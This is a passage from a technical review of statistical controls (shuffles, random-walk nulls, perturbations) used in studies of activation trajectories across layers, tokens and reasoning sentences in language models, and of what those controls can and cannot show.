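Fernando and Guitchounts then plotted each unit's activation on the horizontal axis and its gradient, the change per layer, on the vertical axis. To count rotations, they added up the changes in each path's direction between steps and divided by a full turn. The 4,096 units made 10.74 rotations on average, compared with about zero in the shuffle controls. They liken the paths to unstable periodic orbits, cycles that a system can follow but leaves after a small disturbance.

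Any series that rises and falls will turn clockwise in this plane, because the point moves right above the horizontal axis, where the change is positive, and left below it, where the change is negative. On a smooth path, the direction of travel makes half a turn each time the activation reverses between rising and falling. The number of rotations is therefore about half the number of reversals, whatever caused them.

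Random updates also reverse often. Suppose a unit's updates are independent Gaussian draws of the same typical size, and its gradient at each point is half the difference between the next value and the previous one. This gradient formula is common, but the paper doesn't specify whether it uses it. Under these assumptions, the expected turn per step is √2/8 of a circle. A path of 64 points has 62 changes of direction, so the expected total is 11.0 clockwise rotations. The reported mean of 10.74 is almost the same, so the count alone gives no reason to think the units follow orbits.

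Other features of the plots are also consistent with random updates. The paths changed direction abruptly, circled several centres and often spiralled outwards. Updates that grow with depth would make a random path spiral outwards too.

### Shuffling before or after computing the gradient

For the control, Fernando and Guitchounts permuted the layer order 1,000 times for each unit. They do not say whether they recomputed the gradients after each permutation, and the result depends heavily on this. The table shows the same permutation applied to a short series with and without recomputing the gradients.

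| Procedure | Activations | Gradients | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shuffle | 0 1 2 1 0 −1 −2 −1 0 | 1 1 0 −1 −1 −1 0 1 1 | 1.00 clockwise |
| Shuffle, then compute gradients | 2 −1 0 −1 1 0 −2 1 0 | −3 −1 0 0.5 0.5 −1.5 0.5 1 −1 | 1.73 clockwise |
| Compute gradients, then shuffle | 2 −1 0 −1 1 0 −2 1 0 | 0 −1 1 1 −1 1 0 1 −1 | 1.13 anticlockwise |

If the analyst shuffles the layers before computing the gradients, the shuffled series still rises and falls, and its gradients still match its movements, so it still turns clockwise on balance. For 64 independent Gaussian values, the expected count is about 15 rotations, more than Fernando and Guitchounts found in the real units.

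If the analyst computes the gradients before shuffling, each activation keeps its old gradient, which no longer describes where the path goes next. Reversing a shuffled order reverses the path's rotation, so 1.13 turns anticlockwise become 1.13 turns clockwise. Every order is as likely as its reverse, so the average rotation over all shuffled orders is exactly zero for any data.

The reported average of about zero suggests that Fernando and Guitchounts shuffled the finished points. If so, the control would also have averaged about zero for a random walk. The comparison then shows only that the gradients were calculated from the activations in their original order.

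### Moving the stream to a new position

Fernando and Guitchounts's perturbation experiment is more informative because it changes the network's state. They used PCA to find the two leading axes of the residual stream and laid out a grid of points in that plane, typically 10 by 10. They mapped each point back to 4,096 dimensions, substituted it for the stream at a chosen layer, and followed the path over the next 12 half-layers. All the runs used one short prompt.

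When they moved the stream at layer 7, 15 or 23, the paths tended to return towards the unperturbed one. After moves at layer 0 or 31, the paths varied widely and often ended far away. The result for layer 31 shows little, because it is the last of the 32 layers and leaves almost no room for a path to recover.

In a random walk, later updates don't depend on the current position, so a path displaced by some vector stays displaced by the same vector. A path that returns is therefore evidence that later layers respond to the displacement, and the rotation count cannot provide such evidence.

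The strength of that evidence depends on how much of the displacement disappeared, which should be measured against the original displacement carried forward unchanged. An analyst could draw this baseline on the same plot. The manipulation was also severe, because every substituted vector had the average value in all but two directions and so lost most of the information specific to the prompt. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the model might respond differently to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from other inputs.

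### FlowLens and the smooth curve in PCA

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a smooth path across layers as a finding in itself. Their tool, FlowLens, takes the last token's residual stream at every layer for many prompts and applies a single PCA to all the vectors. In six instruction-tuned models given questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, the points formed coherent curves in order of depth and spread outwards as depth increased.

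Fernando and Guitchounts had plotted residual-stream paths with PCA before FlowLens, which Liu and colleagues believe is the first method to reveal such a trajectory. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2025) had also found that tokens' paths across layers cluster on a low-dimensional surface, and that a random process with few parameters can describe them as a group.

FlowLens has no null model for the curve, but the paper contains most of what is needed to build one. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average length of the stream grew from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. To explain this, Liu and colleagues derive the approximation

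‖r + f‖ ≈ ‖r‖ √(1 + ‖f‖²/‖r‖²),

where r is the stream and f is the update. They say that it applies when the update points roughly along the stream. In fact it is correct when the update is perpendicular to the stream, because only then does the cross term 2r·f vanish. Random updates in thousands of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular to the stream, so the formula describes a random walk. To produce the reported growth, each update would have to be about 59 per cent as long as the stream it joins.

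The equation that gives an ordinary random walk its cosine-shaped components can also be solved for these growing steps. In that solution, the first PCA axis holds about 66 per cent of the variance and the second about 15 per cent. The path moves in one direction along the first axis, with the early layers close together and the later ones far apart. It reverses direction on the second axis about 85 per cent of the way through. Together, the two axes show a smooth curve that spreads outwards in order of depth, much as Liu and colleagues describe.

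This calculation is for a single path, but FlowLens plots many. If each prompt had its own unrelated updates, the paths would scatter in different directions and not share a curve. The shared curve therefore shows that the prompts have part of their updates in common, which is expected because every prompt passes through the same weights. If this common part is large and grows with depth at the same rate, the plot will show a shared curve even if the common part's direction at each layer is random.

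Much of the paper compares models fine-tuned on different proportions of safety data. A random walk does not explain the differences between them, because the same null applies to every model. But a random walk can also produce a smooth curve, so the curve is a poor standard for healthy computation until someone compares it with surrogates.

### Four controls on three models

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) ran a much wider set of controls in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*. They studied GPT-2 Small (12 layers), TinyLlama-1.1B (22 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers), using 30 prompts from each of five families: words from three categories, small variations in wording, analogies, multi-step reasoning and ambiguous words. For most of the 150 prompts, each point on the path is the average of one layer's activation vectors over all tokens. They measured the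 paths in the full activation space, without projecting them.

They report four findings:

- **Convergence.** The convergence index is the average distance from a category's words to other prompts, minus the average distance between words within the category. It rose in the middle and later layers to peaks of 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5.
- **Curvature.** The average angle between one update and the next was 0.71 to 0.83 radians for reasoning prompts, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for variations in wording (p < 0.001 in each model).
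- **Separation of meanings.** The distance between two uses of an ambiguous word, such as a river bank and a savings bank, grew by a factor of 4.9 to 5.6. For unambiguous words, the factor was 1.1.
- **Three phases.** In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the network, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half, and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter.

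Pandey and colleagues compared groups with two-sided Mann-Whitney tests, which use only the ranks of the values, and corrected for multiple comparisons. The table gives their predicted and reported results for each control.

| Control | Prediction | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Random category labels | Convergence near zero at every layer | Peak of 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Untrained model with random weights | No structured geometry | Curvature differs by less than 0.05 radians between prompt families (p = 0.41); similarity between neighbouring layers is above 0.92 throughout |
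| Shuffled layers | Length and curvature become uninformative; convergence loses its order | The steady rise in convergence and the steady separation of meanings disappear; no figures given |
| PCA, UMAP and t-SNE projections | The plots agree | The three phases persist |

The results with random labels matched the prediction, which supports the claim that words from the same category end up closer together than words grouped at random.

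In the untrained models, the gap in curvature between the prompt families almost vanished, which suggests that the gap depends on training. The untrained paths were also smoother than the trained ones, with a similarity above 0.92 at every layer, so training made neighbouring layers in these models less alike. Pandey and colleagues treat the untrained results as confirmation that training creates the three phases. But the smoothness contradicts their prediction that untrained models would have no structured geometry, and it means that a smooth path across layers is not a sign of learning.

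The layer shuffle could hardly have failed, because it was almost certain to remove any steady rise in the convergence index, whatever caused the rise. The index is calculated separately at each layer, so shuffling the layers only reorders its values and leaves the peak value unchanged. The same is true of the distance between two meanings of a word.

The projection control is irrelevant to the four findings. UMAP and t-SNE are non-linear methods for plotting high-dimensional data, and using them can show whether a plotted pattern depends on PCA. The three phases come from cosine similarities in the full space, so the choice of projection does not affect them.

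The paper describes these results inconsistently. According to the abstract, all four effects "vanish" under the shuffled-layer and untrained-model controls, but according to the conclusion, they survive all the controls. These statements are compatible if the first means that the effects are absent from the control data and the second means that the findings hold up against the controls. A more serious problem is that the caption of the plot for ambiguous words attributes its 6.5-fold separation to "mock data". The text reports a 5.6-fold separation for GPT-2, but the starting and final distances it gives, 0.11 and 0.67, have a ratio of 6.1. The separation result needs checking against the original activations before anyone relies on it.

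None of the controls accounts for prompt length. The wording prompts include "cat" and "a small cat", while the reasoning prompts are several short sentences long. Averaging over tokens gives the first token more weight in a short prompt, and in many trained models that token has massive activations. Length could therefore affect curvature in a trained model but not in an untrained one. Many of the wording prompts are also near copies of one another, so 30 prompts provide less independent evidence than the p-values require. Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning prompts of equal length would address both problems.

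### Random updates with matched step sizes

A layer shuffle can rule out only the claim that the order of the layers does not matter. Like any joint shuffle, it rejects that claim even for a pure random walk, whose average turning angle rises from about 1.57 radians (a right angle) to about 2.09 after shuffling.

A stronger null keeps the running sum and randomises the updates. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes one version:

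1. Subtract neighbouring points on the path to get the update at each layer, and record its length.
2. Draw a random direction for each layer, with all directions equally likely.
3. Give each random direction the recorded length, and add up the updates in order.
4. Recompute the statistics, and repeat for 1,000 surrogates.

One of the paper's statistics is the number of turns below 80 or above 100 degrees. The other is the length of the path divided by the distance between its ends. For 32 updates of equal length, that ratio is about √32, or 5.7, under the null, compared with 1 for a straight path.

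Unlike step shuffling, this null preserves the way updates get longer with depth. If the late updates are far longer than the early ones, step shuffling moves some of the long ones to the start, and the test may reject the step-shuffling null for that reason alone.

The paths that Pandey and colleagues report would probably be straighter than this null predicts. Their average curvatures are all below 0.84 radians, against 1.57 for random updates, so successive updates in the trained models tend to point in similar directions. Reasoning prompts have higher curvature than other prompts, but their paths are still straighter on average than random ones. The paper gives no average angle for the untrained models, so it is unclear whether this alignment is learned.

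The matched-step null is also easy to reject for uninteresting reasons. With 4,096 units, the angle between two random directions averages 90 degrees with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so almost no surrogate turn falls outside the range from 80 to 100 degrees. Real updates may lie mostly along a few directions, for example because a handful of units are always large. Two such updates can meet at 60 or 120 degrees even if neither layer's computation depends on the other's. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* attributes any excess over the null to geometry that the transformer has learned, but this kind of imbalance or the architecture could also produce it.

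For data with many prompts, the analyst can make the null stricter by drawing one random rotation per layer and applying it to that layer's updates in every prompt. This preserves the lengths of the updates and the similarities between prompts at each layer, but breaks the relation between layers. It is the appropriate null for FlowLens, whose prompts share a curve.

The analyst can also preserve the favoured directions by keeping each layer's update on the same line and randomly reversing its sign, using the same sign for all prompts. If a path is straighter than these surrogates, its updates consistently reinforce each other. A 12-layer model has 4,096 sign patterns, but reversing every sign leaves the turning angles unchanged, so only 2,048 need to be tested. That is few enough to test them all and obtain an exact p-value.

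## Straightened sentence paths, tested by shuffling words

A path over token positions follows the activation vector within one layer from each token of a text to the next. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, found that these paths bend less sharply in the middle layers of trained language models than in the first layer. They proposed that straightening helps a model predict the next token, because a straight path is easy to continue. To judge whether a path is straight, we need to know how sharply a random path would turn.

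### Curvature and its reference values

Let xₖ be the activation vector at token k, and let vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ be the step to the next token. The curvature at that point is the angle between one step and the next,

cₖ = arccos( vₖ·vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖) ),

and the curvature of a sentence is the average of these angles. It is 0 degrees for a straight line and 180 for a path that keeps doubling back. *Layer by Layer* (2025) uses the same formula and takes low curvature as a sign that a layer represents global rather than local features of a text.

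A high-dimensional random walk turns by almost exactly 90 degrees at every step, because independent directions are nearly perpendicular. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives that the cosine between them has a typical size of 1/√d in d dimensions. For GPT2-XL, which has 1,600 dimensions, this is 0.025.

Independent points produce sharper turns. Take three unrelated vectors of length 1, which in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Then

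(x₂ − x₁)·(x₃ − x₂) ≈ −x₂·x₂ = −1.

Each step has a squared length of about 2, so the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees. The middle point ends one step and starts the next, so the second step partly undoes the first.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, connect the two cases. If each value is φ times the previous value plus fresh noise, the cosine is (φ − 1)/2. This gives 120 degrees when φ is 0 and 90 degrees when φ is 1. For any stationary signal in high dimensions, the same algebra gives

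cos θ = (2ρ₁ − ρ₂ − 1) / (2 − 2ρ₁),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the autocorrelations at one and two steps.

| Random process | Cosine | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Points that resemble those two steps away (ρ₁ = 0, ρ₂ = 0.3) | −0.65 | 131° |
| Independent points | −0.50 | 120° |
| Each value half the previous one plus noise | −0.25 | 104° |
| Average of the last two independent points | 0 | 90° |
| Random walk | 0 | 90° |
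| Noise smoothed by a Gaussian one step wide | 0.43 | 65° |

None of these processes involves prediction. Averaging each point with its predecessor lowers the curvature by 30 degrees, and a little more smoothing makes the path much straighter than a random walk. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so it could also straighten the path.

### Shuffling the states or shuffling the words

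Shuffling the recorded states jointly in time gives an average curvature of exactly 120 degrees, whatever the data and the number of dimensions. Any three distinct points form a triangle whose interior angles add up to 180 degrees, and the path turns by 180 degrees minus the interior angle at the middle point. The shuffle puts each of the three points in the middle equally often, so the interior angle averages 60 degrees and the turn averages 120.

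An analyst who runs the shuffle learns only how much the average curvature varies between orders. A random walk would also have lower curvature than its shuffled copies, just as it would have a shorter path, so a curvature below 120 degrees cannot show that a model straightens its paths in order to predict.

The opposite problem is using the random-walk value when independent points are the right comparison. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) fits a line to GPT-2's states for three preceding words and takes the absolute cosine between the line's direction and the next step. It gives the chance level as 0.029, which is correct for random vectors in 768 dimensions. But the fitted line is parallel to the difference between the first and third points, and the next step starts from the third. Independent points would therefore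 give a cosine of −1/2, or 0.5 in absolute value. One step further ahead, the cosine would fall to chance. Barenholtz describes the structure in GPT-2 as strictly local, but independent points would also produce that pattern.

Shuffling the words before the model reads them is a different experiment from reordering the activation vectors afterward. Each token gets a new context, so the model computes new vectors. The two shuffles give the same result only before the first attention step, and only in models that add no position information to the token embeddings. From that step on, attention combines each token with the tokens that precede it.

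Shuffling the words keeps the architecture, the trained weights and the set of tokens the same. If natural text produces straighter paths than shuffled text, those three things cannot fully explain the straightness. This does not show which property of word order matters, because the shuffle removes grammar, meaning and familiar word pairs at once.

Reversal shows how the two kinds of control differ. Reversing a recorded path leaves every angle unchanged, so it cannot alter the curvature, whereas reversing the input can. Xu and colleagues played speech to WavLM, a neural network trained on recordings of speech, and measured its paths over time. Curvature fell by roughly 40 degrees across the layers for natural speech, less for reversed speech, less still for phase-scrambled speech (which keeps the amplitude spectrum), and least for white noise. An untrained WavLM showed no such fall even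 for natural speech. Comparing these graded inputs is more informative than using a single shuffle because it shows that a speech-like spectrum alone does not produce the full effect.

### Trained and untrained versions of GPT-2

Hosseini and Fedorenko ran 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words through GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. For each sentence, they subtracted the first layer's curvature from that of every later layer. Curvature fell from the early to the middle layers for all sentences. In the late layers, it stayed low for some sentences and rose again for others, perhaps because the model has to convert its activations back into words.

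In an untrained GPT2-XL, curvature did not change systematically across layers, so the architecture and the sentences alone cannot explain the straightening. A 12-layer GPT-2 trained on 1 million words was close to an untrained model, and versions trained on 10 million and 100 million words straightened the paths progressively more. A version trained on 1 billion words had lower absolute curvature, but its drop relative to the first layer was no larger than in the 100-million-word version. Among five trained GPT-2 models with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the larger ones straightened the paths more.

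Two other results connect curvature to prediction. When GPT2-XL continued sentences from their first three tokens, always choosing the most probable next token, its continuations followed straighter paths than the human ones. Sentences whose words were more surprising also had more curved paths in the middle layers, though the correlation was weak.

The untrained control cannot rule out that some of the drop in curvature is a side effect of training. If training gives the first token massive activations, the step away from it points almost entirely along the outlying direction, so the first angle will be close to 90 degrees instead of 120. Hosseini and Fedorenko average the angles over the whole sentence. A sentence of 12 tokens has ten angles, so changing one by 30 degrees lowers the average by 3 degrees. Recomputing the curvature without the first token would show how much of the drop comes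 from its massive activations.

The absolute curvatures are also a problem for the idea of linear extrapolation. In Hosseini and Fedorenko's plots of two layers of GPT2-XL, the sentences have curvatures between roughly 100 and 130 degrees, so their paths turn more sharply than a random walk. If every step has length s and the model predicts the next state by repeating the last step, the prediction misses by s√(2 − 2cos θ), where θ is the curvature. This error is 1.73s at 120 degrees and 1.64s at 110. Predicting no movement would miss by only s. Repeating the last step is the better guess only when the curvature is below 60 degrees.

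Lower curvature can still accompany better predictability because the states change more slowly, even if no direction of travel persists. In the process where each value is φ times the last plus noise, raising φ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the curvature from 120 to 104 degrees, and the current state then predicts 25 per cent of the variance of the next one. Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge a related alternative, that predicting language may favour slowly changing contextual information and straighten the paths indirectly. They suggest training models on artificial data in which the relevant context varies in length. If straightening appeared only with long contexts, slow information would be the better explanation.

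Xu and colleagues use the same connection in their method. Because measurement noise increases measured curvature, they estimated φ from brain scans of people listening to stories and converted it to an angle. By this estimate, curvature was about 3 degrees lower in prefrontal than in auditory cortex, while directly measured angles showed no clear difference. The indirect result is evidence for slower responses in prefrontal cortex, but it supports straighter paths only to the extent that the simple noise model holds.

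Extrapolation might also happen in a small subspace where the path is much straighter than in the full activation space. An average over all 1,600 dimensions could hide this. Testing it without double dipping would require choosing the subspace using one set of sentences and measuring the curvature there using another.

### Shuffled passages in Gemma-2-27B

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) added the word-shuffling test in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. They used the base version of Gemma-2-27B, Google's 27-billion-parameter model, and 600 sequences from LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages whose last word is predictable only from the wider context. Straightening, again relative to the first layer, was greatest in layers 15 to 25. It was weaker when they shuffled the tokens of each passage before running the model.

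They conclude that straightening is not an artefact of the architecture and that it reflects the construction of predictable sequences. The first conclusion is well supported, at least for the difference between the two conditions, because both used the same network and the same tokens. The shuffle also controls for massive activations on the first token, if these occur whichever token comes first. The shuffle is not enough to support the second conclusion, because the shuffled passages differ from the originals in much more than predictability.

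Measuring straightening as a drop in curvature could also enlarge the difference between natural and shuffled text. Natural text may start with a curvature above 120 degrees if tokens resemble those two places away, as they would where short function words alternate with nouns and verbs. Shuffling removes this pattern, so the curvature of natural text may have further to fall. Plotting the absolute curvature of both conditions would show whether natural text ends up straighter than shuffled text or only starts out more curved.

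The position of sentence endings is one feature of word order that may matter. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) reports that straightening in a language model is concentrated at the last word of a sentence, and that surprisal peaks immediately afterwards. A full word shuffle scatters the sentence endings along with everything else. Shuffling words only within each sentence, with the punctuation left in place, would keep the endings and the topic of each sentence while breaking the grammar.

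Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether straightening tracks learning within a prompt. They assigned 36 common words to the points of a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model random walks over the grid as lists of words. Short test walks had straighter paths when they came after a long list than when they came near the start. Across five context lengths, average straightening correlated at 0.99 with the model's scores for valid next words. But this correlation comes from only five averages, and any two quantities that rise steadily with context length will correlate strongly. The late test walks also came at later positions in the prompt, so position may explain some of the straightening. Shuffling the words in the preceding list would remove the grid structure without changing the test walks' positions.

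The pattern did not hold in prompts that taught a task through examples, such as naming a country's capital. The path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example, but the path through the answers did not (p = 0.72), even though Hosseini and colleagues analysed only prompts that the model answered correctly. In a set of riddles, the path through the answers became more curved after eight examples. A model can therefore produce the right answer without straightening the path through it, and a straighter path may reflect only a repeated template.

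### Changing the curvature

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, measured curvature at each token instead of over whole sentences, by averaging the last three angles before each prediction. They compared this curvature with next-token entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, entropy tended to be higher when the path was more curved. The correlation peaked at about 0.15 in the middle layers, where curvature accounted for roughly 2 per cent of the variance. The length of the activation vectors and the size of the steps were weaker predictors in those layers.

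Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, so King and colleagues could track how the link between curvature and entropy changed. In the earliest checkpoints, curvature was high in every layer and barely predicted entropy. At about 0.7 per cent of training, or 2 billion tokens, curvature dropped in the early and middle layers and the correlation rose sharply. The timing is consistent with a connection between the two, but a model learns much else in the same period.

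For a more direct test, they changed one activation vector in a middle layer and let the model continue. Each push was a fifth as long as the step to the next token, and they tried 300 pushes per token from each of five families:

- any direction in the activation space;
- directions in a random plane;
- directions in the plane of the two leading PCA axes of the activations;
- directions in the plane of the two leading PCA axes of that text's own steps;
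- directions in the plane of the two most recent steps.

The change in curvature correlated reliably with the change in entropy only for the last two families, which follow the path. The correlation was strongest for the plane of the two most recent steps. King and colleagues conclude that entropy depends selectively on curvature along the path.

The misaligned pushes are a weaker control than they appear. A small push δ changes entropy by roughly g·δ and curvature by roughly c·δ, where g and c are the directions in which each rises fastest. Across random pushes in the full space, the correlation between the two changes is the cosine between g and c. The vector c lies in the plane of the last two steps, because only movement within that plane alters the angle to first order. When the pushes stay in the plane, the correlation depends only on the part of g inside it, whereas in the full space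 the rest of g lowers the correlation. If g is randomly oriented relative to the plane, the part inside is about √(2/1600) of its length in GPT-2 XL. A correlation of 0.3 within the plane would then shrink to about 0.01 in the full space, even though the model's sensitivity to curvature was the same. King and colleagues reweighted the pushes to match the sizes of their curvature changes, but that does not remove this effect.

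The positive correlation within the plane is still evidence that entropy is related to the direction that increases curvature. If the two were unrelated, the correlation would be negative as often as positive, and its average over many tokens would be near zero. But a push also changes content. Increasing the last angle means subtracting some of the previous step, xₖ₋₁ − xₖ₋₂, from the current state, which removes part of the preceding token's vector and adds part of the one before it. Entropy may rise because the state has lost information about the preceding token, regardless of the path's shape.

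In the late layers of Pythia, pushes within the plane had the opposite effect, and higher curvature went with lower entropy. These pushes also scrambled the model's ranking of possible next tokens, which pushes in the middle layers had left mostly intact. King and colleagues therefore do not treat the late-layer result as evidence about curvature.

They also trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, either penalising or rewarding curvature in layers 7 and 8. The penalised models had slightly lower entropy than ordinary ones on all three test datasets, and the rewarded models had higher entropy on two of the three. Validation loss hardly changed, so the straighter models were more confident without predicting text better on average. The comparison used only sentences whose curvature had moved in the intended direction in both kinds of model, which may make the effect look more consistent than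 it would over all sentences.

### Garden-path sentences and a shuffled classifier

Garden-path sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell" lead readers to a wrong interpretation that a later word forces them to revise. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, looked for this revision in RoBERTa, a model that reads a whole text at once. They gave it the first word of a sentence, then the first two words, and so on, each time recording the vector of a special token at the start of the input. Unlike the paths above, the resulting path follows a single token as the context grows.

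They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish garden-path sentences from unambiguous versions, using the changes between successive vectors. Over 100 training runs, its accuracy averaged about 98.5 per cent on held-out sentences from the same dataset and 99.8 per cent on a second dataset. When they shuffled the recorded changes within each sentence and retrained the network, accuracy fell to about 56 per cent, little better than guessing.

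The original network therefore relied on order. Storer and Zimmerman suspect that it detected a characteristic U-turn where the sentence becomes ambiguous, but acknowledge that they do not definitively show this. The shuffle destroys every ordered feature, including the U-turn, the position of the largest change and the place where an extra word appears. Many of the unambiguous versions contain an added "that". Storer and Zimmerman argue that a network relying on this word would have survived the shuffle, but this is true only if the network could detect the word's effect anywhere in the sequence. A network that had learned to detect it only near the third position would fail just as badly.

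The shuffled data may still contain useful information despite the low accuracy. The changes add up to the same total in any order, so shuffling preserves the difference between the first and last vectors. The network overfitted its training examples quickly, and a simpler classifier given only that difference might do better.

A more selective shuffle could separate these explanations by keeping the changes around the ambiguous words in their original order and moving them as a block to a random place in the sentence. After retraining on such data, a network should still work if it detects the U-turn, but not if it depends on a fixed position. Matching the two groups for added words would remove the simplest remaining cue.

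## Regimes in reasoning traces, tested by shuffling sentences

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Recording one activation vector per sentence turns the trace into a trajectory. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares these trajectories in base models and in versions fine-tuned for reasoning. It concludes that the reasoning models move between distinct regimes, or modes of operation, some of which last for many sentences. One of its main controls is a sentence shuffle, a joint time shuffle of the trajectory.

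The experiments used four pairs of models. Three pairs match a base model (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B or Qwen2.5-14B) with a version trained to imitate the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The fourth matches Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. The problems came from three mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH-500 and SVAMP) and one broader test, MMLU-Pro.

### From sentences to regimes

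The analysis has four steps:

1. Split each trace into sentences, and record the residual stream at the last token of each sentence in one layer. This gives a vector hₜ for sentence t.
2. Train an encoder called CEBRA to map each hₜ to a point zₜ in a few dimensions.
3. Fit a switching dynamical system, which assigns each sentence to one of K regimes.
4. Choose K with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

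Schneider, Lee and Mathis developed CEBRA for brain recordings in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (2022). The user decides which pairs of moments should count as similar, on the basis of behaviour or time, and a neural network learns to place those pairs close together and other pairs far apart. Harrasse and colleagues treated adjacent sentences as similar. The dissimilar pairs were distant sentences from the same trace or sentences from different problems. The encoder minimises

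L = −log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ) ) ],

where z⁺ is a neighbour of z, the z⁻ are the dissimilar sentences, all the vectors have length 1, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates near from far.

According to *BRAID* (2025), a paper on modelling neural activity and behaviour together, CEBRA embeds a short window of data at a time and learns no explicit rule for how one state leads to the next. The switching model supplies that rule. In regime k, the next point is

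zₜ₊₁ = A_k zₜ + b_k + noise,

and the probability of each next regime depends only on the current one. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating each sentence's regime and re-estimating the rules. Persistence is the share of steps from one sentence to the next on which the regime stays the same.

### How a smooth path can look persistent

CEBRA's training favours features that neighbouring sentences share and distant sentences do not. Some features of a trace change quickly, such as the type of word that ends a sentence, and others change slowly, such as progress towards the answer. CEBRA will tend to keep the slow features, so persistence can be higher in the embedding than in the raw activations.

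Slow features produce persistent labels even without regimes. For example, a stationary Gaussian signal can be split into two states, one above its mean and one below. If its one-step autocorrelation is φ, two successive values fall in the same state with probability ½ + arcsin(φ)/π. This probability, the persistence, is 0.86 when φ is 0.9. Two independent signals with φ = 0.95, each split this way, define four states with a persistence of 0.81. The reasoning models in the study have persistences between 0.77 and 0.82.

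BIC might not reject such states, even though one linear rule fully describes the signals. CEBRA's loss puts every embedded point on a sphere. If the switching model uses those points, the noise around each one lies mostly along the sphere's surface, so its direction varies with position. A single Gaussian cannot describe this noise, so several regimes, each covering a patch of the sphere, fit better. Persistence would then measure how slowly the path crosses a patch.

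### Shuffling the sentences

Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the embedded sentences within each trace and refitted the switching model. The table gives the mean number of consecutive sentences in one regime and the gain in R² over a single linear rule. Each cell shows the value for the real order, then for the shuffled order.

| Benchmark and model | Run length, base | Run length, reasoning | Gain, base | Gain, reasoning |
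|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen-1.5B | 2.16 → 1.32 | 6.12 → 2.14 | 0.062 → −0.437 | 0.049 → −0.250 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-14B | 3.20 → 1.96 | 7.98 → 3.04 | 0.075 → −0.341 | 0.061 → −0.349 |
| GSM8K, Llama-8B | 6.48 → 4.55 | 7.82 → 3.05 | 0.088 → −0.165 | 0.039 → −0.166 |
| MATH-500, Qwen-1.5B | 2.42 → 2.12 | 6.05 → 2.59 | 0.072 → −0.225 | 0.035 → −0.229 |
| MATH-500, Qwen-14B | 2.82 → 1.87 | 3.45 → 1.84 | 0.068 → −0.217 | 0.064 → −0.220 |
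| MATH-500, Llama-8B | 3.91 → 3.71 | 6.79 → 2.14 | 0.116 → −0.047 | 0.042 → −0.233 |

The gain turned negative in every setting. The difference in run length between reasoning and base models shrank in all 12 comparisons (four benchmarks for each of the three smaller model pairs) and changed sign in six.

The negative gains in the shuffled traces rule out one serious artefact. A switching model can seem to predict well if it infers the regime from the sentence it is predicting. For example, pure Gaussian noise is unpredictable, but if an analyst sorts the values by sign after seeing them and "predicts" each value with its group's mean, R² is 0.64. Inferring the regime this way would have produced a gain in the shuffled traces too.

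The shuffle does not show whether the persistence came from the language model or the encoder. Harrasse and colleagues trained the encoder on the real order and kept its embeddings fixed when they shuffled. If the encoder had created the long runs by drawing neighbouring sentences together, the shuffle would have broken up those runs too. An analyst could test for this by shuffling the raw activation vectors, training a new encoder on the shuffled order, and then fitting the switching model. Any persistence that appeared would come from the encoder.

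A smooth path without regimes would also lose its long runs and its predictability under a joint time shuffle. This alternative fits one pattern in the real order, where switching helped the base model more than the reasoning model in all six rows of the table. If reasoning models follow smoother paths, a single linear rule will predict those paths better, leaving less for extra regimes to add, and the paths will cross fewer boundaries.

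Run lengths have two further problems. In base Llama-8B on MATH-500, shuffling hardly shortened the runs, so they were long mostly because sentences in the same trace tended to share a regime, whatever their order. Run length also depends on the length of the trace. If each sentence has a 0.8 probability of staying in the previous sentence's regime, a six-sentence trace has runs of about 3.0 sentences and a 60-sentence trace has runs of about 4.7. Reasoning models usually write longer traces, which could account for part of their advantage in run length.

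### Changing the training pairs and the prior

Harrasse and colleagues tested the encoder more directly by retraining it with similar pairs made of random non-adjacent sentences from the same trace. They then fitted the switching model to the sentences in their real order, with K fixed at 5. Mean persistence over the 12 comparisons fell from 0.66 to 0.58 in the base models and from 0.81 to 0.79 in the reasoning models. Reasoning models still had higher persistence in all 12, though only by 0.66 to 0.65 for Qwen-14B on MATH-500.

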